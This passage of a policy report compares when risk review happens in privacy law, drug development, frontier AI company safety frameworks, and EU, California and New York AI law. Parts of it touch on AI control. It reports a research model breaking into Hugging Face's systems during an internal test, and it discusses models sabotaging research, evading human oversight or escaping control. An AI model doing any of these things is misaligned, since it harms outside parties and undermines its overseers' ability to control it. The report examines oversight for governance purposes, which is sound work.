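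Even a vague legal duty gives reviewers standing. Without one, a busy product manager can refuse a privacy specialist who asks to see a design in its first week. Under the GDPR, the company must seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one, and must finish the impact assessment before processing starts. The specialist can point out that skipping the assessment is itself an offence, even if nothing goes wrong. The company then has to listen, although it can still overrule the advice.

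There is very little evidence on how often early privacy review changes a design. Regulators' decisions are a poor source because they record failures. If a reviewer persuades a team in its first week to stop collecting phone numbers, there will be no leak for a regulator to investigate. A fair test would compare similar projects assessed at different stages, counting the changes engineers made and the hours they spent. Privacy has no obvious counterpart to the software study of 171 projects, so there are no reliable figures for the savings that advocates promise or the burden that companies complain of.

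The EDPB's form could make such a study easier. It has spaces for the planned launch date, the date the company completed the assessment, the alternatives it considered and whether it has put each safeguard in place. With enough completed forms, a researcher could check whether assessments that finish months before launch lead to more changes than those that finish the week before. But companies would have to share their forms, and the form leaves publication up to each company.

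## What does drug development show about finding risks early?

Drug companies and their regulators have decades of figures on when projects fail and what each stage costs, which the software and privacy fields mostly lack. Only about one in eight of the drugs that large companies test on people reaches the market. Late failures are expensive, so the industry has tried hard to identify drugs that will fail earlier in development.

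### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Suppose a company believes that blocking a particular protein would relieve asthma. Its chemists look for compounds that block the protein, and its toxicologists give the most promising ones to animals, usually a rodent and a larger species such as the dog. To start human trials in the United States, the company then submits the animal results, the manufacturing method and a plan for the first trial to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to stop the trial.

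In phase I, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to learn what dose the body tolerates. In phase II, they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it works. The company can then meet with the FDA to discuss what the final trials must show, because a trial that measures the wrong thing can waste years. Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. If the results are good, the company applies for approval and submits its evidence from every earlier stage. After approval, doctors and companies report suspected side effects, and the FDA can demand further studies or add warnings.

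DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, estimate that it takes an average of about two and a half years to get from making a compound to first giving it to a person, and about eight more years to get to approval.

The FDA's first required review comes before anyone takes the drug, and later ones come before many more people do. A company does not need the FDA's permission to choose which protein a drug will target, although a bad choice can make all the later work fail. The company can ask for a meeting before trials start, and the FDA has reported shorter development times for drugs whose makers did so. That is weak evidence that the meetings save time, because companies choose whether to ask, and well-organised ones may be both more likely to ask and faster at running trials.

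### What a failed drug costs

DiMasi and colleagues studied 1,442 drugs that large companies first tested on people between 1995 and 2007, and estimated that 11.83% would win approval. Ten companies gave them confidential cost data on a sample of 106 drugs. In 2013 dollars, the averages were:

| Stage | Drugs that enter it, out of 100 | Cost per drug that enters it | Cost spread over all drugs that start trials |
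|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 100 | $25.3 million | $25.3 million |
| Phase II | 59.5 | $58.6 million | $34.9 million |
| Phase III | 21.1 | $255.4 million | $54.0 million |

The last column adds up to $114.2 million for each drug that starts trials. Each approved drug also has to pay for the ones that failed:

$114.2 million ÷ 0.1183 ≈ $965 million per approved drug

Research before human trials adds $430 million, which brings the total to $1,395 million. DiMasi and colleagues also add the return the company could have earned by investing that money elsewhere in the meantime. At 10.5% a year, this raises the total to $2,558 million.

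Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020), in *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine*, used public records and estimated a much lower cost, with a median of $985 million and a mean of about $1.3 billion. They found usable figures for only 63 of 355 drugs, mostly from small and medium-sized companies. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* gives two possible reasons for the gap: larger companies may run more expensive trials, and DiMasi and colleagues assumed that fewer drugs succeed. Trust is also at issue, because most earlier estimates relied on confidential data that companies had volunteered to researchers with financial ties to the industry, according to *Average cost of developing a new drug*, a statement from the London School of Economics, where Wouters worked.

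The true figure matters a lot in arguments about drug prices but less for the timing of review, because failures make up much of the cost under any of these methods. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* that developing one drug costs $172.7 million before counting failures. Including failures nearly triples this to $515.8 million, and adding the cost of capital brings it to $879.3 million.

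However, most of these failures have causes other than safety. *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes* describes an analysis of 174 drug projects that failed between phase II and the application for approval in 2013–2015. About half failed because the drug did not work well enough, and about a quarter because it was not safe enough. Much of what the industry knows about failing early is therefore about finding ineffective drugs rather than dangerous ones.

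### Quick win, fast fail

The figures from DiMasi and colleagues show how much money drug companies could save by finding failures earlier. Of 100 drugs that start trials, about 21 reach phase III, and nine of those fail there or in regulatory review. If a free test at the end of phase II could pick out half of those nine, a company would avoid four or five phase III programmes and save almost $1.2 billion. Its clinical cost per approved drug would fall from $965 million to about $865 million, even though no more drugs would succeed.

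In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly based a strategy they called "quick win, fast fail" on this kind of arithmetic. A company runs small, cheap studies to test the biggest doubt about a drug, such as whether it affects the disease at all, before it pays for large trials. Fewer drugs enter the expensive phases, and those that do are more likely to succeed. The company spends the savings on finding better candidates.

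This strategy allows some tests to wait. McKinsey's *The road to positive R&D returns* gives the example of two-year studies of whether a drug causes cancer, which companies often begin before they know whether the drug works in patients. Most drugs then fail, and the money spent on these studies is wasted. Eli Lilly set up a unit called Chorus that concentrates on the work most likely to show whether a drug will fail. A slow, expensive safety study may have to come later, as long as its results arrive before the people it is meant to protect are at risk.

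The saving also depends on how often the early test wrongly rejects a drug. If the imaginary test also rejected one in ten of the drugs that would have won approval, the cost per approved drug would rise to about $933 million. If it rejected one in seven, the company would save nothing, and patients would also lose those drugs.

### AstraZeneca's review of its own failures

In 2011, scientists at AstraZeneca finished a review of more than 140 of the company's drug projects from 2005 to 2010. BioPharma Dive reports that 59% of the company's drugs passed phase I, compared with 48% across the industry, but only 15% passed phase II, compared with 29%. AstraZeneca had apparently carried forward drugs that other companies would have dropped after phase I, and paid for another round of trials before finding out that they failed.

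Safety problems, mostly organ damage, were the main reason for more than half of the closures. In phase II, projects usually closed because the drug did not work. Krol (2014) reports in *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* that in 40% of the closures for lack of efficacy, the team had lacked either clear evidence linking its target to the disease or a good animal model. A reviewer could have spotted this weakness before the first trial.

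But AstraZeneca had judged its teams by how many compounds they had in testing, which gave them a reason to promote weak ones. The back-up drugs that teams chose to replace a lead drug if it failed were often only slight variations on it. One project had seven related back-ups, and all of them failed because of the same finding in toxicity tests before human trials. An extra early review would probably have achieved little as long as managers rewarded teams for keeping drugs in testing.

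The company then began to judge projects by a "5R framework": the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. Teams had to explain how their drug would act on the disease, and the company ran fewer projects. Krol reports that by 2014 a smaller share of its drugs passed phase I and a larger share passed phase II, as one would expect if drugs were failing earlier.

AstraZeneca later reported that its success rate, from choosing a candidate drug to completing phase III, had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. But the company changed many things at once. *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026) lists changes to how it chose targets, modelled doses, selected patients and tested for safety, any of which might have helped. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that the data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug,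 so the framework had not yet been shown to work on unfamiliar biology. As with Microsoft's security lifecycle, there was also no comparison group, and AstraZeneca had more room to improve because it started well below the industry average. The result supports the reforms as a whole but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from looking for risks earlier.

Across the industry, earlier testing has not made trials more likely to succeed. *Need for NAMs*, a review of 60 published failure rates, finds that about 91% of drugs entering trials in the 2000s and 2010s failed, much the same as in the 1960s. But the share of failures caused by the way the body absorbed, distributed or broke down the drug fell from about 40% in 1991 to below 10% by 2000, according to figures that Filipova and colleagues discuss. Companies had begun to check for these problems before human trials. The overall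 rate may have stayed high because drugs that passed the new checks failed later for other reasons, or because companies took on harder diseases. The steady failure rate therefore doesn't prove that the early checks were useless, but it is a reason not to expect one better test to fix the whole process.

### How well do early tests predict harm?

Animal tests are the main safety check before people take a drug. *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Olson, Betton and colleagues, 2000) covers 221 serious toxic effects that 150 drugs had caused in people, such as those that ended a project or limited the dose. In 71% of cases, at least one animal species had shown harm in the same part of the body. Larger animals, mostly dogs, showed matching harm in 63% of cases, and rodents did in 43%. Of the matching effects, 94% first appeared in animal studies that lasted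 a month or less.

Animal tests predicted 75% of the harms that first appeared in phase I human trials, but only 52% of those that first appeared in phase III. The second figure is rough because it is based on only 21 harms. If the pattern is real, harms missed by one early test are also more likely to be missed by the next, so two early tests together protect people less well than their separate success rates would suggest.

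Olson and colleagues surveyed only drugs that had harmed people, so they could not count false alarms, where a drug is toxic in animals but not in people. *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (Liu and Fan, 2026) reports the results of an industry study of 182 drugs that did. When animals showed a toxic effect, people showed it too in 43% of cases, and when animals showed none, people were unaffected in 86%. Researchers often give animals much higher doses than patients would take, which may explain some of the false alarms.

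Even that study leaves out the drugs that companies abandoned after animal tests. Filipova and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many of those drugs would have been safe in people. Some of these researchers work for groups that oppose animal experiments, but their opponents lack this data too.

Early tests work best when scientists understand exactly how the harm arises. The hERG channel lets potassium out of heart muscle cells, which helps the heart reset between beats. A drug that blocks the channel can delay the reset, which appears on a heart trace as a longer "QT interval". In rare cases this leads to a fatal heart rhythm. The hay fever drug terfenadine left the American market in the late 1990s for this reason. Chemists can now use cells in a dish to test whether a compound blocks the channel, and alter or drop it before any animal receives it. Liu and Fan report that earlier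 large studies found animal results useful for predicting certain effects in people, including QT prolongation.

The hERG test can still lead companies to reject good drugs. For example, verapamil, a long-established heart medicine, blocks the channel but rarely causes this rhythm problem, because it also blocks a calcium channel and the two effects largely cancel out. Researchers have therefore developed tests that measure several channels together. But companies usually stop developing the compounds they reject, so they rarely find out which rejections were mistakes.

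### What comes to light after approval

Even phase III trials are too small to find rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take it has a 74% chance of having no cases.

*Postmarket drug safety-related actions* followed 560 new drugs for a median of twelve years after approval. The FDA took safety action on 130 of them, or 23%. The study counted withdrawals, new or stronger boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and public safety notices. Safety withdrawals were rare, at 1.4% according to AJMC, a health-care journal, so in most cases the late discovery led to better instructions for using the drug.

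Regulators sometimes accept more uncertainty to get a drug to patients sooner. The FDA grants some cancer drugs accelerated approval on early signs of benefit, such as shrinking tumours, and asks for firmer evidence later. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* finds that 36 of 52 such drugs later had a safety action, typically about two years after approval. This count includes ordinary additions to a label's warnings, so it is not comparable with the 23%. It does show that a company and its regulator may still have a lot to learn about a drug after release, even if the drug is worth having.

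A risk can also be confirmed late despite an early warning. The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in 1999. The next year, a large trial found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. It withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a trial against a placebo found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it. By then millions of people had used the drug. Reviewers conducting an additional review in 2000 would have seen the first trial's result, but they would have needed the power to require a better trial to settle whether Merck was right. That trial would also have had to be long, because the difference between the groups in the placebo trial became clear only after about eighteen months.

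### Should governments approve AI models like drugs?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, based its proposals for AI regulation in *Safe before sale* (2023) on the FDA. It wanted regulators to examine the most capable models throughout their development and use, and to require developers to get approval at several points. As with drugs, the developer would bear the burden of proving that the model was safe.

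Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more cautious in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They doubt that drug approval would suit frontier models if copied unchanged. The FDA approves a specific product for a stated use, whereas an AI regulator would struggle even to define the product, because several companies may help build, adapt and run it. There is no settled list of harms to test for, and some harms could spread well beyond the people who use the model. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, and they think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could remove some of the obstacles. Other critics of licensing worry that small companies, unlike large ones, would not cope with a long approval process.

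Drug companies and developers of frontier models also spend most heavily at different stages. A drug company can usually make enough of a compound for its first trial quite cheaply and spends far more on phase III, so it saves a lot by stopping before then. The developer of a frontier model spends heavily on pre-training before it has anything that behaves like the finished product. To stop before that expense, it would have to rely on what it learned from a smaller training run or from its previous model.

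The FDA's first review, which comes before a drug is tested in people, may be easier to adapt to AI than its final approval. An experimental drug doesn't affect the public until someone takes it, and the FDA reviews the evidence before that happens. An AI model can do damage during internal deployment, so a government that copied only the final approval would review models too late.

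## Where does review enter at the leading AI companies?

The companies that build frontier models have set most of their own review gates, although California and the European Union now add legal duties. The companies describe these gates in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it needs stronger safeguards.

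METR, a research group that tests AI models, compares companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It reports that companies set out when they will test their models and commit to halting development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic differ a lot in what they require before training continues or before staff start using a model.

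### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI therefore has one review before staff use the model for ordinary work and another before the public gets it.

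Reviewers have to reassess the safeguards at each stage because different ones matter. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment and monitors it, since it does not think it can yet rely on the model to behave well. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. Isolation then helps much less, so reviewers need evidence about how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it. OpenAI gets some of this evidence by recreating its staff's past coding sessions and observing what the new model does in them.

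Before release, OpenAI runs more tests, publishes the results and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. Reviewers also go back over the alerts that monitoring raised during internal use. An advantage of having two gates is that the second group of reviewers can learn from weeks of real work done since the first group met.

The main reviewer is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group advises on safeguards and approves the threat models behind each threshold, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm. 日本時事新聞 reports that the group may check decisions at each stage, so it apparently does not have to approve every move.

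The thresholds come from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI last updated in April 2025. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a "High" model would significantly increase an existing danger and a "Critical" one would create a new kind of danger. For example, a model is High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

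OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model, but a Critical model needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI must also apply security controls while it develops a High model, and a model with High cyber ability needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. But only a Critical finding requires OpenAI to halt further development, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it has considerable control over the length of the halt.

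This rule first applied in August 2026, after OpenAI tested a forthcoming model called Astra and could not rule out Critical cyber ability. The company planned to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18, OpenAI described the evidence as preliminary. It confirmed the finding on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

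Less than four weeks passed between the public warning and the release. OpenAI strengthened its protections before release because of the finding, but a rule about development took effect only when development was nearly over. This could easily happen again, because a company can act on this kind of threshold only after it observes a dangerous ability, and many abilities are hard to observe until post-training. Such a rule does not help reviewers who want to influence the plan for a model or its data.

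OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer suited the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version by early December.

OpenAI has a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. When OpenAI (2026) introduced it in May, the company said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The legal framework applies at fewer stages. It covers models that OpenAI has released, and it covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight.

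In that document, OpenAI also argues that monitoring after release is often a better way to deal with harmful manipulation, such as covert political campaigns, than testing a model beforehand. This is plausible, because a single persuasive message may look harmless until someone sees that the same customer has sent it from a thousand fake accounts, and testers working before release have no customers to observe. They could still measure how persuasive the model is, and Google has a threshold for manipulation.

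### Google

Google requires its fullest review just before release. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) requires a "critical capability assessment" before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Testers compare the model with thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. To avoid underestimating the model, they try to give it the tools and computing power that a determined user might.

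Google also sets alert thresholds, which should warn it that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, Google works out how close the danger is and draws up a response, usually adding safeguards. But if Google decides that the model is still far from the dangerous level and the risk is acceptable, it may change the alert threshold instead. That is sensible if the original threshold was too sensitive, but it lets the people responding to an alert change the threshold that triggered it.

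Most new versions of a model get a lighter check. Suppose Google has released a model and then trains it further to write better code. At the end of the post-training run, staff look at some of the checkpoints, considering the model's size, its origins and its scores on general tests. They repeat the full assessment only if the new version has meaningfully greater abilities and Google believes that these could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. This saves work on minor updates, but an improvement in a dangerous skill might not show up in general tests. Google may miss it unless staff also run the short versions of its danger tests, which are optional at this step.

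Google can skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, if its internal governance body accepts the remaining risk.

If a model crosses a threshold for misuse, such as helping someone build a weapon, Google must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before release, but not before internal use or further training. For risks from AI research and from a model pursuing its own aims, Google must also do so before high-risk internal use. Google's reason for the difference is that the harm could come from different kinds of deployment. A model that can help build weapons is mainly dangerous when outsiders use it, whereas a model that sabotages research could do damage inside the company.

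The framework does not require these safeguards before further training for either type of risk. Google must still judge that the model's weights are secure enough at every stage, and it can meet this condition by matching the security of other models with similar abilities. If the weights are secure enough, a dangerous ability alone does not require Google to stop training under the framework.

When it judges the risk of misuse, Google also considers what other public models can already do. If a competitor has released a similar model with few safeguards, Google's release adds less danger. A model that seemed too risky in March might therefore be acceptable in September, after a rival's release. A review early in development is less conclusive because nobody yet knows what else will be available when the model is ready.

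### Anthropic

Anthropic does most of its public risk assessment on a schedule. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly available model, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. These internal models include, at a minimum, any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

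Anthropic must publish a separate analysis between reports within 30 days of either of two events. The first is the release of a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. The second is a finding that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those models.

The 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, which may be some time after staff start using the model. If they start on March 1 and the company recognises the greater risk on March 15, the analysis is due by April 14, after more than six weeks of use. Anthropic may well study the risks privately before anyone uses the model, but this rule does not require it to. The next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to use the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable. Because the report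 comes after the decision, it may improve only later ones.

Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for further development and deployment. They send the approved report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other companies already create.

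Outside reviewers get involved even later. Anthropic gives them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes eventually to complete the outside review before the board and the trust see the report. For now, outside review is required only if the trust requests it, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information an outsider would need to judge the risk.

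The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models, and so can presumably block them. But Anthropic no longer promises to stop training or deployment whenever a model crosses a threshold without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it replaced its earlier commitment of this kind with safety recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

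Anthropic's reason is that a careful company could make the world less safe by pausing while others carried on. The least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a serious argument, but it counts against any effective gate, early or late, because such a gate will sometimes hold a company back while its rivals continue. Anthropic still commits to delaying development in a few situations, such as when it has both a model that can automate AI research and a clear lead over everyone else. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

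Thresholds had also become harder to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. But Anthropic (2026) admits on its page of policy updates that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and involved more subjective judgement than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. OpenAI has sometimes responded to the same difficulty by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Both approaches are safer than waiting for proof, but OpenAI's also triggers the stronger safeguards.

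### Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI

Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate," before and during training. The words "as appropriate" let each company decide whether it needs the earlier reviews.

Meta's February 2025 framework was structured like OpenAI's. Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk, and to withhold one that posed a high risk, until it had reduced the risk. xAI's August 2025 framework set numerical targets for deployment, such as a limit on how often a model may answer dangerous questions. A numerical target is easier to check than a general promise, but a company can only check it once it has a model that answers questions.

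### The gates compared

The table sets out the main points at which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have committed to reviewing severe risks.

| Company | Stage | Trigger | Who decides | Can the review block the next step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training | Evidence of Critical ability | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Yes, until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards |
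| OpenAI | Staff use | Any move out of the research environment | Internal reviewers, with possible checks by the Safety Advisory Group | Yes |
| OpenAI | Release | Any move to outside users | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Yes |
| Google | Further training | A model reaches a dangerous level | Internal governance body | Only if the weights are not secure enough |
| Google | Staff use | High-risk use of a model that reaches a level for AI research or misalignment | Internal governance body | Yes |
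| Google | Release | A new frontier model, or a much more capable version | Internal governance body | Yes |
| Anthropic | Staff use | A finding that a model in use poses significantly greater risk | Responsible Scaling Officer | Not beforehand, because staff are already using the model |
| Anthropic | Release | A model significantly more capable than those already analysed | Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, if the officer withholds approval |
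| Anthropic | Any stage | Three to six months since the last Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | It can change later plans |

Release is the only stage at which all three companies have a review that can block the next step. Of the reviews that can block staff use, OpenAI's is the broadest because it applies to every frontier model that leaves the research environment. Whether Google's applies depends on what the model can do and how staff will use it.

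None of these reviews has to take place before pre-training. The frameworks deal with severe risks, and Google and Anthropic describe theirs as one part of their wider safety practices. Others in the company, such as lawyers and privacy specialists, may still examine the plan or the data under other policies. But if a reviewer objected to a data source because it contained dangerous biological knowledge, none of the gates in the table would require the company to answer before training began.

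All of these decisions also rest with people inside the company, even where a board committee oversees them. A "yes" in the last column means the company has given its reviewers or managers a way to stop. It is much harder to tell from a published policy how often they would use it when facing a commercial deadline.

### From computing power to the calendar

Early frameworks were more specific about testing during training. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic tested its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method). Under its first framework, from 2024, Google aimed to test at every sixfold increase. These increases triggered tests automatically, so nobody had to notice a warning sign first.

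Suppose the last model a company tested used 1 unit of effective compute, and its next one will use 100. With a fourfold rule, tests come due at 4, 16 and 64 units. With a sixfold rule, they come due at 6 and 36. In general:

number of tests during the run = log(total growth) ÷ log(growth between tests), rounded down

Under the fourfold rule, most of the tests come early. The company would test after 4%, 16% and 64% of the run, so it could stop before spending most of the money, but it would train for the last third without another compulsory test.

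Anthropic also wanted a safety buffer, so its tests were meant to give warning while a model's effective compute was still one-sixth of the dangerous level. If danger began at 60 units, for example, the warning zone would run from 10 to 60. Because tests took place at every fourfold increase, at least one would fall within this sixfold range. On the schedule above, that would be the test at 16 units.

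The scheme depended on predicting what a model could do with six times the computing power, and Anthropic found that it could not predict this confidently with its methods. After a year, Anthropic reported that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the buffer. Some of its tests also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step.

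Besides following the fourfold rule, Anthropic had to repeat its tests every three months to catch improvements from post-training, and it finished one round three days late. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter deadline had pushed teams to test often when they should have been making the tests more thorough. A company has an obvious interest in loosening its own deadlines, but Anthropic disclosed its poor tests as well as its late ones, which makes the explanation more believable. Frequent review may therefore leave reviewers less time to find out whether their tests work, because they are always preparing for the next round.

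Computing power was becoming a less reliable signal of a model's abilities. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI noted that advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less additional training than before. A company that waited for a fourfold increase in computing power before reviewing a model might miss a large jump in ability. Models were also coming out more often, so OpenAI moved towards automated tests it could run on each one and occasional deeper investigations.

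The current triggers at Google and Anthropic reflect these problems. Google looks for changes in ability after post-training, and Anthropic relies on regular reports and its own judgement about which models pose greater risks. Both approaches can prompt a review after an improvement that uses little extra computing power. But they lack one advantage of the old rule, which required a test partway through a large training run even if nobody suspected a problem.

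OpenAI moved its risk review back towards training in 2026. Its first framework, from December 2023, had already allowed for limits on development as well as deployment, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a summary in AGORA, a database of AI policies. But in July 2026, during an internal test, a research model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible, so a review before release would not have covered it.

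Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring that model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was about the size of the model in the July incident. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power required. The requirement applies from the start of reinforcement learning, whether or not anyone has found a Critical ability.

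Monitoring can catch bad behaviour during training, but nobody has to approve the training before it continues. OpenAI has proposed something closer to an approval step. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an aspiration and was still working on a framework to put the practice into rules.

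## At which stages does the law require review?

The European Union and California have laws in force on the most capable AI models, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. All three require companies to assess and report on severe risks, mostly around the time of release, but leave the decision to go ahead to the companies.

For example, a large company might reserve chips for a model in January, train it from March to June, give it to staff in July and release it in October.

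### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to do serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training uses more than a set amount of computing power. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text of the rule, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies often know early because they plan large training runs and allocate the computing power in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains. The imaginary developer could therefore have to notify the Commission in January, before training starts.

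This duty applies to a particular model earlier than any other duty in the three laws. But the notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can reject the argument. The article doesn't require the developer to wait for an answer before training the model.

Article 55, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), requires developers of these models to evaluate them and to reduce systemic risks that may come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. The word "development" suggests that lawmakers were thinking about risks before release, but the article sets no date for the assessment. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) advises that the evaluation is due, in particular,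 before the model first goes on the market, which would give the imaginary developer until October.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific about timing. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the Commission in some other way that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to run lighter tests at trigger points they set in advance. A trigger could be a date, a stage of development, or an amount of computing power, as in the early policies of Anthropic and Google. Signatories also write a Safety and Security Model Report for the Commission's AI Office before the model goes on the market.

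*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) points out that the Act does not say explicitly whether it covers internal use. The Code's definition of "use", however, includes use by the signatory itself. The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model so far, including to develop or oversee other models, but the AI Office might not receive this information until October, three months after staff started working with the model.

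The Act also requires developers of all general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A novelist could learn from the summary that a company had trained on a pirated library and then complain, but it would be too late to object before the model was trained.

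### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as shown in the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model and intends to use that much computing power, so a newcomer could be covered before it finishes a model.

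Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from internal use. It must also cover how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". This is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring a gate before internal use. But Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard for the company's plan.

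Companies must follow their own frameworks, so a review they volunteer to do can become legally binding. If the imaginary developer promises to review its data before training and then skips the review, California can seek a penalty, but skipping the review breaks no rule if the developer never promised it. The law therefore gives cautious developers a reason to promise less. A developer can also drop a promise, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. While amending the bill, the California Legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is very little compared with the cost of a training run.

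The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer does not have to publish a report for as long as only its own staff use the model.

For internal use, a large developer instead sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. If the imaginary developer's summaries are due at the end of June and September, the state may first hear about the model after almost three months of use. The summaries are confidential, though an earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish these assessments.

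New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended text closely follows California's law. But according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as a model escaping their control and injuring someone. California allows 15 days. New York's regulator must also agree if a developer wants to provide internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months.

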